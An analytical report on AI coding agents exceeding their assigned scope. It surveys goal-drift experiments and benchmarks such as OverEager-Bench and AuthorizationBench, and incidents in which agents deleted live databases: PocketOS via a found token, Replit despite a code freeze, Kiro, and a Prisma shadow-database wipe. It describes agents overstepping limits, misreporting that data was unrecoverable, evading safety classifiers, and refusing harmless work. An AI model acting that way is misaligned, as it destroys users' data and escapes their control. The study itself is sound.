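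A constraint can also weaken while it is still in the history. Gamage found that agents follow prohibitions less well as a conversation grows, and attributed this to diluted attention. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes this problem from its own subject, the deletion of constraints by compaction. An operator can check a summary for a missing rule, but it is much harder to tell whether a rule that remains in context still influences the model.

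### Helpful extensions

An agent can overstep even when it has its full history and no attacker is involved, because users rarely list everything that is off limits. The agent has to guess where the job ends, and doing slightly more than the user asked often looks like doing the job better. For example, an agent might start a paid plan so that it can test a monitoring service properly.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in scenarios built around such guesses. In one, a user casually asks an agent to tidy a folder that holds two junk files, two project files and .env.old, the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A cautious agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest. Three of the four coding agents tested deleted the passwords, and one of those three, Claude Code, deleted every file in the folder. Claude Code would still have passed a test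 that checked only whether the junk was gone.

Qu and colleagues define an overeager action formally. If A is the set of actions that the request authorizes, explicitly or implicitly, then an action op is overeager when

op ∉ A, and op either changes something or reads from a sensitive location.

This is close to this report's definition of an out-of-scope action, except that it leaves out harmless reading. It doesn't specify how to decide what belongs in A. Qu and colleagues decided that in advance for each scenario, which an operator can seldom do. They also found that agents overstepped far less when the prompt spelled out the permitted scope.

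Deleting the password file is still file clean-up, so it is not necessarily task drift. But the same reasoning can lead an agent into another class of task. An agent told to reduce a company's software costs might find an unused subscription and cancel it because that seems to be what the user wants, moving from analysis to account administration.

### Chains of subgoals

Unlike a helpful extension, which adds something to the job, a chain of subgoals starts from something the job needs. By step 5 of the checkout session, the most recent problem in the agent's history is a failed password, and the developer's request is many tool calls back. The agent may pursue the latest subgoal further than the request justifies, or keep pursuing it after it has served its purpose.

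Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied whether agents return to their original goal. They placed four models in a simulated stock market and gave each the goal of either maximizing profit or minimizing the carbon emissions of its holdings. Each stock suited one goal or the other. The drift score for purchases was the share of the budget spent on goal-aligned stocks in an undisturbed run, minus the share in the test run. An agent whose share fell from 80% to 60% would score 0.2.

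In the first experiment, emails and news articles pressured the agent to pursue the other goal without ordering it to switch. With a plainly worded goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to seek profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to cut emissions. A prompt that called the goal the agent's "one and only" reduced drift substantially. Messages that appealed to the agent's helpfulness or honesty caused more drift than those that bluntly demanded a change.

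The second experiment is closer to a chain of subgoals. The agent had to seek profit for a while to serve its real goal of cutting emissions, then recognize when that phase was over and switch back. Drift grew with the length of the profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of trading, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, some with profit phases of more than 90,000 tokens. Agents were generally worse at selling the old stocks than at choosing new ones. So an agent can drift by failing to undo what it did for a subgoal, for example by leaving a temporary permission in place after a repair.

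Arike and colleagues concluded that the models drifted because they were copying the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this conclusion were not statistically significant. When they replaced the profit phase with filler of the same length, drift mostly fell, so distance from the original instruction did not seem to be the main cause. When they filled the history with meaningless replies from the agent, drift rose with the number of replies.

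Newer models handled the original pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar simulation and found almost no drift over 30 rounds in any model except GPT-4o mini. It then had the other models continue for ten rounds from the history of a GPT-4o mini run that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. The two Gemini and Claude versions that reason at length before acting usually named the right goal but had trouble pursuing it. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the trading experiments. In a simulated emergency room, most models recovered from an inherited history, so the effect depends heavily on the setting.

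*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested for drift in coding agents. Each agent received 12 requests in a row under a standing rule, such as to favour speed by relying on an earlier login check instead of repeating it. The code contained comments in favour of the opposite. When the rule favoured speed and the comments called for more security, GPT-5 mini was breaking the rule in all ten runs by the ninth request, while Haiku 4.5 never broke it. Agents gave up rules that conflicted with security or privacy more readily than rules that protected security or privacy, so much of this drift was toward what most engineers would consider better practice. The sternest comments were worded as orders, which makes some of these cases hard to distinguish from prompt injection.

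In all of these experiments, the agent's aim changed but it kept doing the same kind of work, either trading stocks or writing code. The experiments show that earlier behaviour and repeated pressure can make an agent depart from its instructions, but they don't measure how often a chain of subgoals leads it into another task class. The models tested are also several releases behind the current ones.

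### Does authority pass along the chain?

Someone could defend the agent by arguing that a chain of subgoals never leaves the request at all. Applied to the checkout session, the argument runs as follows:

1. The developer authorized the agent to fix the test.
2. Anyone who authorizes an end also authorizes reasonable means to it.
3. Adding the column is a reasonable means to fixing the test, running the migration is a reasonable means to adding the column, and using another credential is a reasonable means to running the migration.
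4. So the developer authorized the agent to use another credential.

The first premise is a fact about the session, and the second resembles the agency-law rule on necessary and incidental acts. But that rule is based on the principal's objectives, while the credential is a means to running the migration, which is the agent's own subgoal. The conclusion follows only if a reasonable means to a reasonable means is also a reasonable means to the original end.

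That assumption is false. The driver in the earlier example is allowed to buy gasoline to deliver a package. If the payment card fails, it is reasonable to get cash for the gasoline, and selling the spare wheel is a quick way to get cash. But nobody would say that the car's owner authorized the sale by asking for a delivery.

A chain of reasonable steps can lead to an unreasonable action, partly because reasonableness depends on proportion and small excesses multiply. Suppose people tolerate a means that is up to twice as risky as the step it serves. After five links, an action could be 32 times as risky as the first step without any single link looking excessive. The alternatives also change along the chain. Once the agent has committed to running the migration, a second credential may look like the only way forward. To fulfill the original request, however, the agent could instead change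 the checkout code or ask the developer for a new password.

As with the hospital referral, a step is not permitted just because it serves the task's purpose. The argument may be tempting because every link in the chain can be part of a plan to fix the test, just as selling the wheel can be part of a plan to deliver the package.

All delegated work consists of chains of subgoals, so an agent's authority has to extend past the first step. To find a bug, for example, it may have to open a file and read an error. Opening the file is fine because the developer would expect it from anyone fixing a test, however many subgoals lie in between. Each step has to be something the developer would expect given the request, even if the step before it was approved.

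The defender could instead tighten the third premise so that a means counts as reasonable only if the developer would accept it as part of the job. The argument then works, but the chain is unnecessary, because using the second credential must meet that standard directly.

The most awkward reply is a challenge to name the first unauthorized step. Readers of the checkout session will disagree about which it is, but that doesn't mean every step was within the developer's authority. The lack of a clear boundary is still a problem for an agent that decides one step at a time, because it may never meet a step that looks much worse than the last. An operator can help by drawing a somewhat arbitrary line, such as allowing the agent to use only credentials the developer has supplied.

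### Small risks over fifty steps

Even an agent that judges each step against the request will sometimes judge wrongly. Suppose each step has a 98% chance of staying in scope, independently of the others. The chance that all of a session's fifty steps stay in scope is then

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

or 36%. The chance of a clean session falls below one half at the 35th step. To keep 90% of fifty-step sessions entirely in scope, the agent would need a rate of about 99.8% per step, or roughly one error in 475 steps.

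The 98% is only an illustration, and the steps in a session are probably not independent, because they share a history. If compaction removes a rule, every later step runs without it. Some models continued GPT-4o mini's drift, which suggests that one departure can make the next more likely. In the speed-rule experiment, GPT-5 mini broke the rule more often as the session went on, so a rate measured over its first few requests would have greatly overstated how well it followed the rule.

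Dependence can also make the formula underestimate the number of clean sessions. In the same experiments, another model, Grok Code Fast 1, broke its rule at every step in one of ten runs and never broke it in the other nine, so the average violation rate was 10% per step. If the steps had been independent, only 28% of 12-step runs would have been clean (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28), but 90% were.

Both patterns can have the same average. If 98% of steps are in scope, a fifty-step session contains one out-of-scope step on average. Nearly two-thirds of sessions might contain one or a few, or 95% might contain none and 5% contain twenty each. In the second case, an operator who reviewed a handful of sessions would probably see nothing wrong. But one out-of-scope step would be strong evidence that more will follow, and a harness that halted the session at the first one could prevent most of the others.

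## How often agents exceed the task they were given

In 2026 measurements, agents overstepped their task in anywhere from under 1% to more than half of runs. The rates vary partly because the agents differed and partly because the researchers counted different things. The main studies counted out-of-scope actions of every kind, including excessive steps taken as part of the requested work, and none measured task drift separately.

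### Traps in ordinary coding jobs

The example of the folder with the only copy of the passwords comes from OverEager-Bench, a set of 500 small coding jobs built by Qu and colleagues. Each job can be finished safely but contains at least one trap, usually a file that the agent has no authority to delete, change or read. In another job, a user asks an agent to deploy a service to staging, and its folder holds an old command history that contains a database password. An agent that searches the history and uses the password falls into two traps, even if the deployment succeeds.

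The researchers logged each agent's commands and file operations, compared the folder before and after each run, and applied fixed rules to the record. A run counted as overeager if the agent set off at least one trap. They kept a job only if a cautious scripted agent set off fewer traps than a reckless one.

Across about 7,500 runs and 15 combinations of harness and model, agents exceeded their task in 10.8% of runs on average. Rates ranged from 5.4% to 27.7% in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which tend to proceed without checking, and from 0.2% to 4.5% in OpenHands, which Qu and colleagues describe as asking whether to continue. Claude Sonnet 4.6 exceeded its task in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands.

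The experiment can't show whether asking for approval prevents overstepping, because Qu and colleagues switched off confirmation prompts in every harness, including OpenHands. The harnesses also differ in their built-in instructions and tools, which could explain the gap just as well.

The rules also raised some false alarms. When people reviewed 50 of the runs, they agreed with the rules on 19 of the 25 flagged runs and found no oversteps that the rules had missed. The false alarms all came from one kind of scenario, in which a rule could fire on an empty folder. When the benchmark was repeated with the model GLM-4.6 in Claude Code, 11 of the 62 flagged runs came from that kind of scenario, so the true rate for this combination is probably a little lower than reported.

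*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much the same team, reversed the earlier result for OpenHands. It ran 500 scenarios on each of 20 combinations and counted 19.51% of the 10,000 runs as overeager. OpenHands had the highest average of the four harnesses, at 36.16%, and the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in OpenHands was 42.8%, compared with 1.1% in the earlier study.

SNARE searches for scenarios that provoke overstepping. After each batch of runs, it favours the kinds of scenario that have most often made the agent being tested overstep, but still gives each of 24 categories a minimum number of runs. It also adds pressure, such as a note that a demo starts in five minutes, a message supposedly forwarded from the company's chief technology officer, or tempting files. It counts a run as overeager if the agent adds or removes any file without being asked, even if the agent avoids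 the traps.

The file rule probably explains most of the difference. In the 16 combinations Qu and colleagues charted over time, the traps alone caught an average of only 1.6% to 6.5% of runs at any stage. The researchers acknowledge that the file rule flags files a user would have accepted, so a leftover scratch file can count as much as a leaked password.

The agents also probably had authority in some cases. SNARE adds sentences to requests, including "Feel free to clean up anything else", which most people would read as widening the request, but the traps stay the same. Of the 26 scenarios in which at least 80% of the combinations tested fell into the trap, 11 are labelled for explicit or implied permission. Qu and colleagues call 19.51% an elicitation rate, which measures how often their method can provoke the behaviour, and say it does not estimate how common the behaviour is.

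### Does stating the scope help?

Before building the 500 jobs, Qu and colleagues ran a pilot with 76 scenarios, each in two versions. The versions were identical except that one included a paragraph stating what the user had consented to. Without that paragraph, the share of runs in which the agent overstepped rose from 0.0% to 17.1% (13 of 76) for GLM-4.6 in Claude Code, from 3.9% to 21.1% for MiniMax-M2.7, and from 3.9% to 15.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

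Qu and colleagues see this as a flaw in benchmark design. A test that lists the permitted actions measures whether an agent can follow that list, but users seldom write one. A score of 0.0% on such a test does not mean the agent will be just as careful when a user only says "fix the failing checkout test".

An operator could also read the result as advice to state the scope of a request. This is compatible with the first reading, which is about predicting what agents do with vague requests. But the case for this advice depends on the size of the effect, which the pilot probably exaggerates. The researchers picked the pilot scenarios by hand, and one of the pilot rates was unstable, at 21.1% with one set of generated scenarios and 6.6% with another.

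The difference is much smaller on the main benchmark. With GLM-4.6 in Claude Code, the rate was 14.4% when the scenario marked no limits and 11.8% when it explicitly marked some things as out of scope. Each group had fewer than 170 scenarios, so the result is compatible with a useful effect or with none. The 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 10 percentage points to an increase of about 5.

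Qu and colleagues attribute the smaller difference to the other features they varied at the same time, such as the style of the prompt and the number of distracting files. Varying them adds noise, but should shrink the average effect only if the statement helps less under some of the new conditions. The main benchmark is therefore the better guide to a typical job, though not a precise one.

Tests of agents that operate a computer through its screen provide better evidence that explicit statements can work. *SEAM* (2026) gave these agents tasks in which information on the screen showed that completing the task would cause harm. Openly available and flagship models went ahead in 70.9% to 91.6% of cases without extended reasoning, and in 17.5% to 51.9% with it. When the user's instruction included one sentence describing the hazard, the rates for general-purpose models fell to between 1.1%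 and 22.0%. The study concerned harm rather than authority, but an agent could plausibly miss a limit on its authority in the same way, by failing to connect a fact on the screen with the action it is about to take.

Agents sometimes cross explicit limits that block their goal. *ScopeBench* (2026) gave agents 30 security-testing jobs with stated boundaries and placed the goal outside them, so agents could succeed only by crossing the boundaries. They did so in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs, depending on the model. *ScopeBench* treats these figures as an upper bound on how often agents would cross the boundaries if a permitted route existed.

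Real jobs sometimes come close to such a dead end, as when the staging credential fails at step 5 of the checkout session. This is where the agent would be most likely to break an instruction to use only that credential, because following it would mean abandoning an approach it had pursued for several steps.

### Contracts built from real cases

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuthorizationBench, a benchmark that extends beyond programming. Its 286 tasks cover ten areas, including travel, finance and healthcare, and were developed from 44 public cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions.

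Each task has an authorization contract, which consists of the user's instruction, the criteria for completing it, and a list of actions the agent is not authorized to take. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and allows it to consult a forum. The contract does not authorize posting from the user's account. If the agent posts some of the user's code in a forum reply and then reports the correct fix, it has completed the task but exceeded its authority.

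The contract names only a few forbidden actions, so it does not have to list everything that a request implicitly authorizes. But the benchmark misses any overstep not on the list. The researchers left the forbidden actions technically possible and made sure the agent could finish without them. A simulated user answered the agent's questions and refused forbidden proposals, but never volunteered a warning. A language model judged the runs, and a human reviewer agreed with its verdict on authority in 97 of 100 runs.

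Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, which covered four models, each tested at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses. Rates for individual combinations ranged from 10.5% for one using GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one using GLM 5.3. The rate was 19.1% among runs that completed the task, so completing the task did not indicate that the agent had stayed within its authority.

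*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) found much the same in office work. Across 201 tasks and 11 models, agents caused unauthorized side effects in 15.2% of runs overall and in 12.8% of the runs that reached the user's goal. The risk was highest when the request was ambiguous, but the rate still averaged 8.4% on traps without ambiguity, so clearer wording would prevent only some of the side effects.

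More reasoning barely changed the overall rate in AuthorizationBench, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. But GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. An agent that works longer has more chances to notice a limit, but it may also explore further. When a user asked for a sales target from the agent's workspace, Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort searched folders outside the workspace and opened a private finance file before it ran out of steps.

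Some form of prompt injection, in which instructions are planted for the agent to find, appeared in 118 of the 286 tasks. Agents overstepped less often under injection than under ordinary pressure. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, the rates were 17.6% with injection and 23.5% with ordinary pressure. Ordinary pressures included an official procedure that took longer than a shortcut, an urgent item beside the assigned one, and a person without authority who said that an extra step would be fine. Developers may have trained their models harder against injections than against these everyday situations. The planted instructions were also fixed in advance, whereas a determined attacker could keep adjusting an instruction until it worked.

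Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs where they consulted the user before completing the task, and in 21.6% of the other runs. The association remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and area of work. Asking may prevent oversteps, but agents may also ask more often when a boundary is easy to see and they would have overstepped less anyway. In 214 of the 313 runs where the agent both asked the user something and overstepped, it asked only after the first overstep, too late to prevent it. The simulated user was also unusually dependable, since a real user may be away or may approve a request without reading it.

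To check whether the results were stable, the researchers had every combination attempt 30 of the tasks three times. The agent overstepped at least once in 24.3% of these sets of three. If the risk had been an independent 19.2% in each run, the figure would have been about 47% (1 − 0.808³). Evidently, the same agent oversteps repeatedly on some tasks and rarely or never on others. An operator could therefore find many of the risky tasks by testing an agent a few times on each of its regular jobs. However, each run was limited to five minutes and 35 turns, so the results provide little evidence about drift late in a long session.

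### From test results to everyday use

The benchmarks use tasks designed to tempt agents. User complaints come from ordinary work, but they are no better a measure of how often agents overstep. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for accounts of agents mishandling delegated work. The search found 6,623 instances in 4,367 posts, and the researchers sorted the instances into a 23-category taxonomy called MANDATE. Acting outside the scope of the task accounted for 498 of the instances (7.5%), and improper delegation to subagents accounted for 0.6%.

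The 7.5% is a share of complaints, not of tasks, so it would stay the same if every kind of failure became ten times rarer. The categories also overlap. An agent that alters a database after the user said to leave it alone could count as expanding the scope or as violating an instruction, and the latter category accounts for 13.0% of the instances. The complaints also exclude failures that users didn't notice.

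Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, showing each one descriptions of five kinds of failure. The categories these users had experienced most often were not the most common ones on Reddit, and the correlation between the two rankings was close to zero. The users also expected the most severe failures to be the hardest to notice. If they are right, both the survey and Reddit would miss some of the worst oversteps. Their most common long-term remedy was to change the agent's instructions. One user had begun to state the limits of each job and to read every change before accepting it, which suggests that this user thought neither precaution was enough alone.

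Monitoring by a developer comes closer to measuring how often agents overstep in real use. Anthropic reports that in internal monitoring of Claude Opus 5, it found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, attempts to gain illegitimate access to a service. Together, these occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 19.2% in AuthorizationBench because a completion is roughly one model response, and a task can take dozens. If a task took fifty completions and the incidents were independent, 0.01% per completion would mean about 0.5% of tasks. The monitoring figure also covers only a few kinds of overstep, so it would probably not include a clean-up that deleted too much.

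To estimate from a benchmark how often agents overstep in the field, we would need to know how often ordinary work presents a similar temptation. If one task in twenty did, and agents gave in 19.2% of the time, they would overstep in about 1% of all tasks. If every second task did, they would overstep in almost 10%. None of these studies measured how often such temptations arise, and the frequency surely differs between a programmer's laptop and a customer service desk. Operators may also use approval prompts or permission classifiers (models that screen each action before the harness carries it out), which would lower the rate further.

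The benchmarks are hard to compare even with one another. SNARE's 19.51% and AuthorizationBench's 19.2% are nearly equal by coincidence. SNARE counts unrequested files and searches for scenarios that provoke overreach, while AuthorizationBench counts only actions named in a contract, and the two used different models. Such choices can also affect how harnesses rank. OpenHands had the lowest rates in one study and the highest in the next.

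*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) uses a language model to read the whole transcript and judge whether the agent materially exceeded what a reasonable user would believe they had authorized. The model gives one score for how far the agent exceeded its authority and another for how serious the consequences are, including whether the user can reverse them. This method could give operators more useful results because it can catch oversteps that nobody listed beforehand and it distinguishes an unrequested comment in a file from a deleted database. However, the results depend on how the model interprets "a reasonable user".

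### Change of task class or excess within one

Few of the oversteps in these studies clearly move the agent into a different class of work. OverEager-Bench sorts oversteps by the damage done or the rule broken, so its rates combine drift into another class with oversteps within the same class, such as deleting the password file. Searching the command history for a password during a deployment is drift because it moves the work into credential management, much as step 5 of the checkout session does.

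How to classify other cases depends on how broadly the operator defines its task classes. For example, a user asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in Claude Code, to make a failing test of an administration page pass, and the agent rewrote the login check so that it let everyone through. Editing code to fix a failing test is debugging, but this edit also changed who could open the page, which many companies would regard as access control.

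The repeat with GLM-4.6 in Claude Code allows a rough estimate of how often drift occurs. Of the 62 flagged runs, the agent took credentials in 8, which is a fairly clear change of class. It weakened a safety control in another 11 and altered configuration in another 9. Counting only the 8 credential cases as drift would give 13% of the flagged runs, or 1.6% of all 500 runs in the repeat. Counting all 28 would give 45% of the flagged runs, or 5.6% of the total. The numbers are small and come from jobs with traps in them, so the useful part is the width of the range, which depends entirely on how a class is defined.

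AuthorizationBench contains more obvious changes of class. It opens with an agent that should only suggest which emails to delete but deletes some itself, and the forum task has a similar boundary between reading and posting. The agent in the checkout session crosses the same kind of boundary at step 8, when it goes from comparing services to buying one. But Zhang and colleagues classify their tasks by area, type of pressure and harm, so their 19.2% also includes agents that did too much of the work they were assigned.

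In MANDATE, the category closest to task drift is probably role violation, such as when an agent that should only give advice starts rewriting the document. Role violations made up 0.8% of the complaints. The larger scope category covers any work outside the task, so some of its 498 instances must also be drift.

An operator that has defined its own task classes could measure drift directly by labeling each request with the classes it calls for and each action with its class. Comparing the labels would show how often the agent acted outside the requested classes, and a person could then check whether the request had implied the extra class.

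### Newer models

OverEager-Bench tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7. SNARE tested the first three, along with GLM-5 and MiniMax-M2. AuthorizationBench tested the newest set, which consisted of Claude Sonnet 5, GLM 5.3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. It used Claude Opus 5.5 only as a judge. None of the three benchmarks tested a GPT-6 model or Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models.

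Developers' statements suggest that the problem persists in later models. According to *The Agent Knew* (2026), OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned release because, its head of safety systems said, the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". Anthropic says that Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Its analysis of the model's internals indicates that the model represents these actions as transgressive while carrying them out. Neither statement includes a rate to compare with the benchmarks.

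The screen-based tests in *SEAM* included two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The proprietary models rarely carried out the harmful action, but some also left much of the harmless work undone. Claude Opus 5 stopped on 23.8% to 32.5% of the harmless tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol at high effort caused harm in only 0.2% of the hazardous runs, but in 93% of them it ran until it reached the step limit. A low rate of overstepping is therefore a good result only if the agent also finishes its assigned work.

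## From debugging to infrastructure changes

The cause of a software fault is often outside the code. A configuration file may contain the wrong address, a password may have expired, or a database may lack a column. An agent has to inspect these to find the cause, which is still debugging, but repairing them changes the infrastructure, meaning the servers, storage, databases and credentials that the program depends on.

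The agent debugs and changes infrastructure in the same terminal, so no change of tool marks the point where debugging ends. A customer of the hosting company Railway lost a live database while debugging on 13 April 2026. According to *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), the database would not start because two volumes (units of disk storage) were attached at the same place. Removing one was a sensible repair, but the customer deleted the one with the live data. The post doesn't mention an agent, so this may have been an ordinary human mistake.

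Database tools can also lead an agent to destructive commands. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, gives examples from Prisma, which makes database tools and published the article. When older versions of its software reached a state they could not manage, they suggested a command that wipes the whole database. When a warning blocks an automated command, the error message may include the option that overrides it. Debugging often involves following error messages, so an agent can arrive at such a command without looking for it. In one case Madden cites, a request about a single database field ended with 87 tables deleted because a configuration file pointed to the live database.

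### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its live database, which Railway hosted. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gave this sequence the next day:

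1. The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch.
3. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, which nobody had asked it to do.
4. It needed an API token, a kind of password that lets a program give orders to a service. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
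5. It sent Railway a single request to delete a volume, which it identified by a string of letters and digits. Railway did not ask for confirmation.
6. The volume contained the live database, and the backups stored in the same volume disappeared with it. The deletion took nine seconds.

The newest backup that PocketOS could still reach was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

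Railway recovered all the data about two days after the deletion. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes for Railway that the company keeps separate disaster backups at another site, whether or not the customer has set up backups. He adds that the deletion had made the volume's own backups look unavailable. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces a post in which Crane confirms the recovery. Earlier reports, such as Heise's *AI agent deletes data*, describe PocketOS as running on a three-month-old copy, which was true when Crane wrote his first account.

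### Conflicting accounts of the provider and the token

Several reports confuse the companies involved. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, describes Cursor as Railway's code editor, while Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, says Anthropic operates Cursor. Information Age correctly reports that Anysphere makes Cursor; Anthropic supplied only the model, and Railway supplied only the hosting.

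Accounts of the credential also differ. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, describes it as a key for Amazon's cloud service, but Crane and Abdelwahab both identify it as a Railway token that the agent found in a file. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Leib that the agent had been "granted" a token with full permissions, and TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that PocketOS let the agent work with production-level access. Both descriptions treat the agent's ability to use the token as permission to use it. PocketOS left the token where the agent could read it, but there is no sign that anyone gave the agent that permission.

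Crane and Railway disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane writes that every Railway token had full permissions and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. According to Abdelwahab, Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project, and a project token could be limited to one environment, such as staging. PocketOS had the broadest kind, but Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's token page did not make the choice obvious.

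Abdelwahab and Crane could both be partly right. Abdelwahab's narrower tokens are limited in where they work, whereas Crane wanted limits on what a token can do. A token for managing a live service's domains has to work on the live project, so it might still have been able to delete the live volume unless Railway also restricted what the token could do.

The agent's own explanation is weaker evidence than either account, because a model writes such an explanation afterwards and it may be a plausible story instead of the actual cause. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It also said it had broken a rule against destructive commands, but the rule it quoted covers commands in Git, a program that tracks versions of code, so it applied to deleting a volume only by analogy.

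### Access without authority

The PocketOS agent changed task class at least twice, from a routine staging job to searching for credentials and then to deleting storage. The deletion was probably unnecessary, because the agent could have asked for the correct credential first. Wiping a disposable database and creating a new one can fix some password mismatches, because the new database starts with a new password, but Crane doesn't describe this mismatch in enough detail to tell whether that would have worked. The deletion also falls outside incidental authority, since deleting storage with a token for web domains is not an ordinary way to repair a staging login.

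Railway's system checked only the agent's access. Abdelwahab explains that it treated the request like any other with a valid token, including those from automated release scripts. The system could not check the agent's authority because the request contained nothing about the task. flyingpenguin's *Help! Nobody (Cursor Running Opus Agent) Just Burned PocketOS to the Ground*, a post on a security blog, argues that this policy is untenable when no accountable person is making the request.

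Railway had the best chance to foresee the problem. Eleven days earlier, one of its employees had told antjanlaban that volumes deleted through the API were gone immediately, while deletions made in the website's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. PocketOS could have noticed that its backups shared a volume with the data, since Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume also deletes its backups. PocketOS is harder to blame for misjudging the token, because Railway admitted that the page that issued it was unclear. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that deletions through the API would also be reversible for 48 hours.

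### Replit, Kiro and a database taken for a test copy

In July 2025, an agent made by Replit, which offers app-building tools, deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software businesses. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had declared a code freeze, which bars all changes to the system, and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. According to SaaStr, the agent ran destructive commands after some database queries returned empty results. The database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself (Fortune, 2025).

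Whether the class changed depends on what counts as app development. Building an app normally includes changing its database, and Replit at that time used one database for both development and live data. But the freeze had prohibited all changes, so the deletion was out of scope under any definition, and no permitted task needed it. Replit could have foreseen the risk from the shared database. Lemkin didn't know that his test and live data shared a database, but he had seen the agent ignore the freeze. The Stack (2025) notes that Lemkin never published his exact prompts, and it questions whether such a quickly built project counts as "production". Replit now connects its agent's sessions to a separate development database.

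The facts of the Kiro case are less settled. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes a Financial Times investigation into a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025. Engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes, and it chose to delete an environment and rebuild it. Amazon blames a misconfigured role, which granted broader permissions than intended. It says the outage affected one cost-tracking service in one region and prompted no customer inquiries. The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving an AI tool, but Amazon told GeekWire that this one happened outside its cloud business.

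flyingpenguin's *AWS in Panic Mode to Coverup AI Caused Outage* describes the original task as fixing a bug. If so, the agent moved from debugging to infrastructure. If the engineers had asked it to repair the environment, rebuilding may have been within the class, though still a drastic choice. Amazon has not described the fault, so it is unclear whether a smaller repair would have worked. A senior employee called the outages "entirely foreseeable". Amazon normally required a second person to approve such changes, which suggests that it already knew the risk when people made them, but the engineers using Kiro did not need that approval.

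According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), Claude Opus 5 wiped a live database in July 2026 while repairing the database structure of a developer's personal project. It ran a harmless-sounding Prisma command, `migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure. Prisma rebuilds one version in a temporary "shadow" database, which it first empties without asking for confirmation. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address as the shadow database.

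Prisma deleted all 22 tables and began to rebuild them from an old set of migration files. Two tables were not restored even as empty tables, because the files predated them, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report whose title quotes the agent's admission of fault. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

This case involved little or no drift. The developer had been reworking some web pages, but had connected the agent to the live database and allowed it to fix problems with the structure, so database work was part of the request. The request didn't include wiping the data, and the comparison didn't require it, since an empty scratch database would have been enough. Prisma had warned users in its documentation never to give the same address for both databases. The developer could have foreseen that an agent with full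 access to live data might damage it, though probably not through this command.

### Credentials or the agent's choice

Some commentators blame the people who gave these agents so much access. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* concludes that the PocketOS agent "guessed wrong with root access", meaning unrestricted control. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a discussion on Railway's forum, one customer told the others that they would be fine if they did not leave live keys in random files. Madden calls such losses "tool failures", and Amazon insists that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand.

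Others put more weight on what the agent did with its access. Abdelwahab writes that nobody told the PocketOS agent to delete a database, and that it judged deletion a reasonable step toward fixing something else. Crane blames Cursor as well as Railway, although he considers Railway's failings arguably worse. Most of these parties have an interest in the answer. Amazon sells Kiro, Madden's article promotes a new version of Prisma, Abdelwahab works for the host, and Crane's company stored the token.

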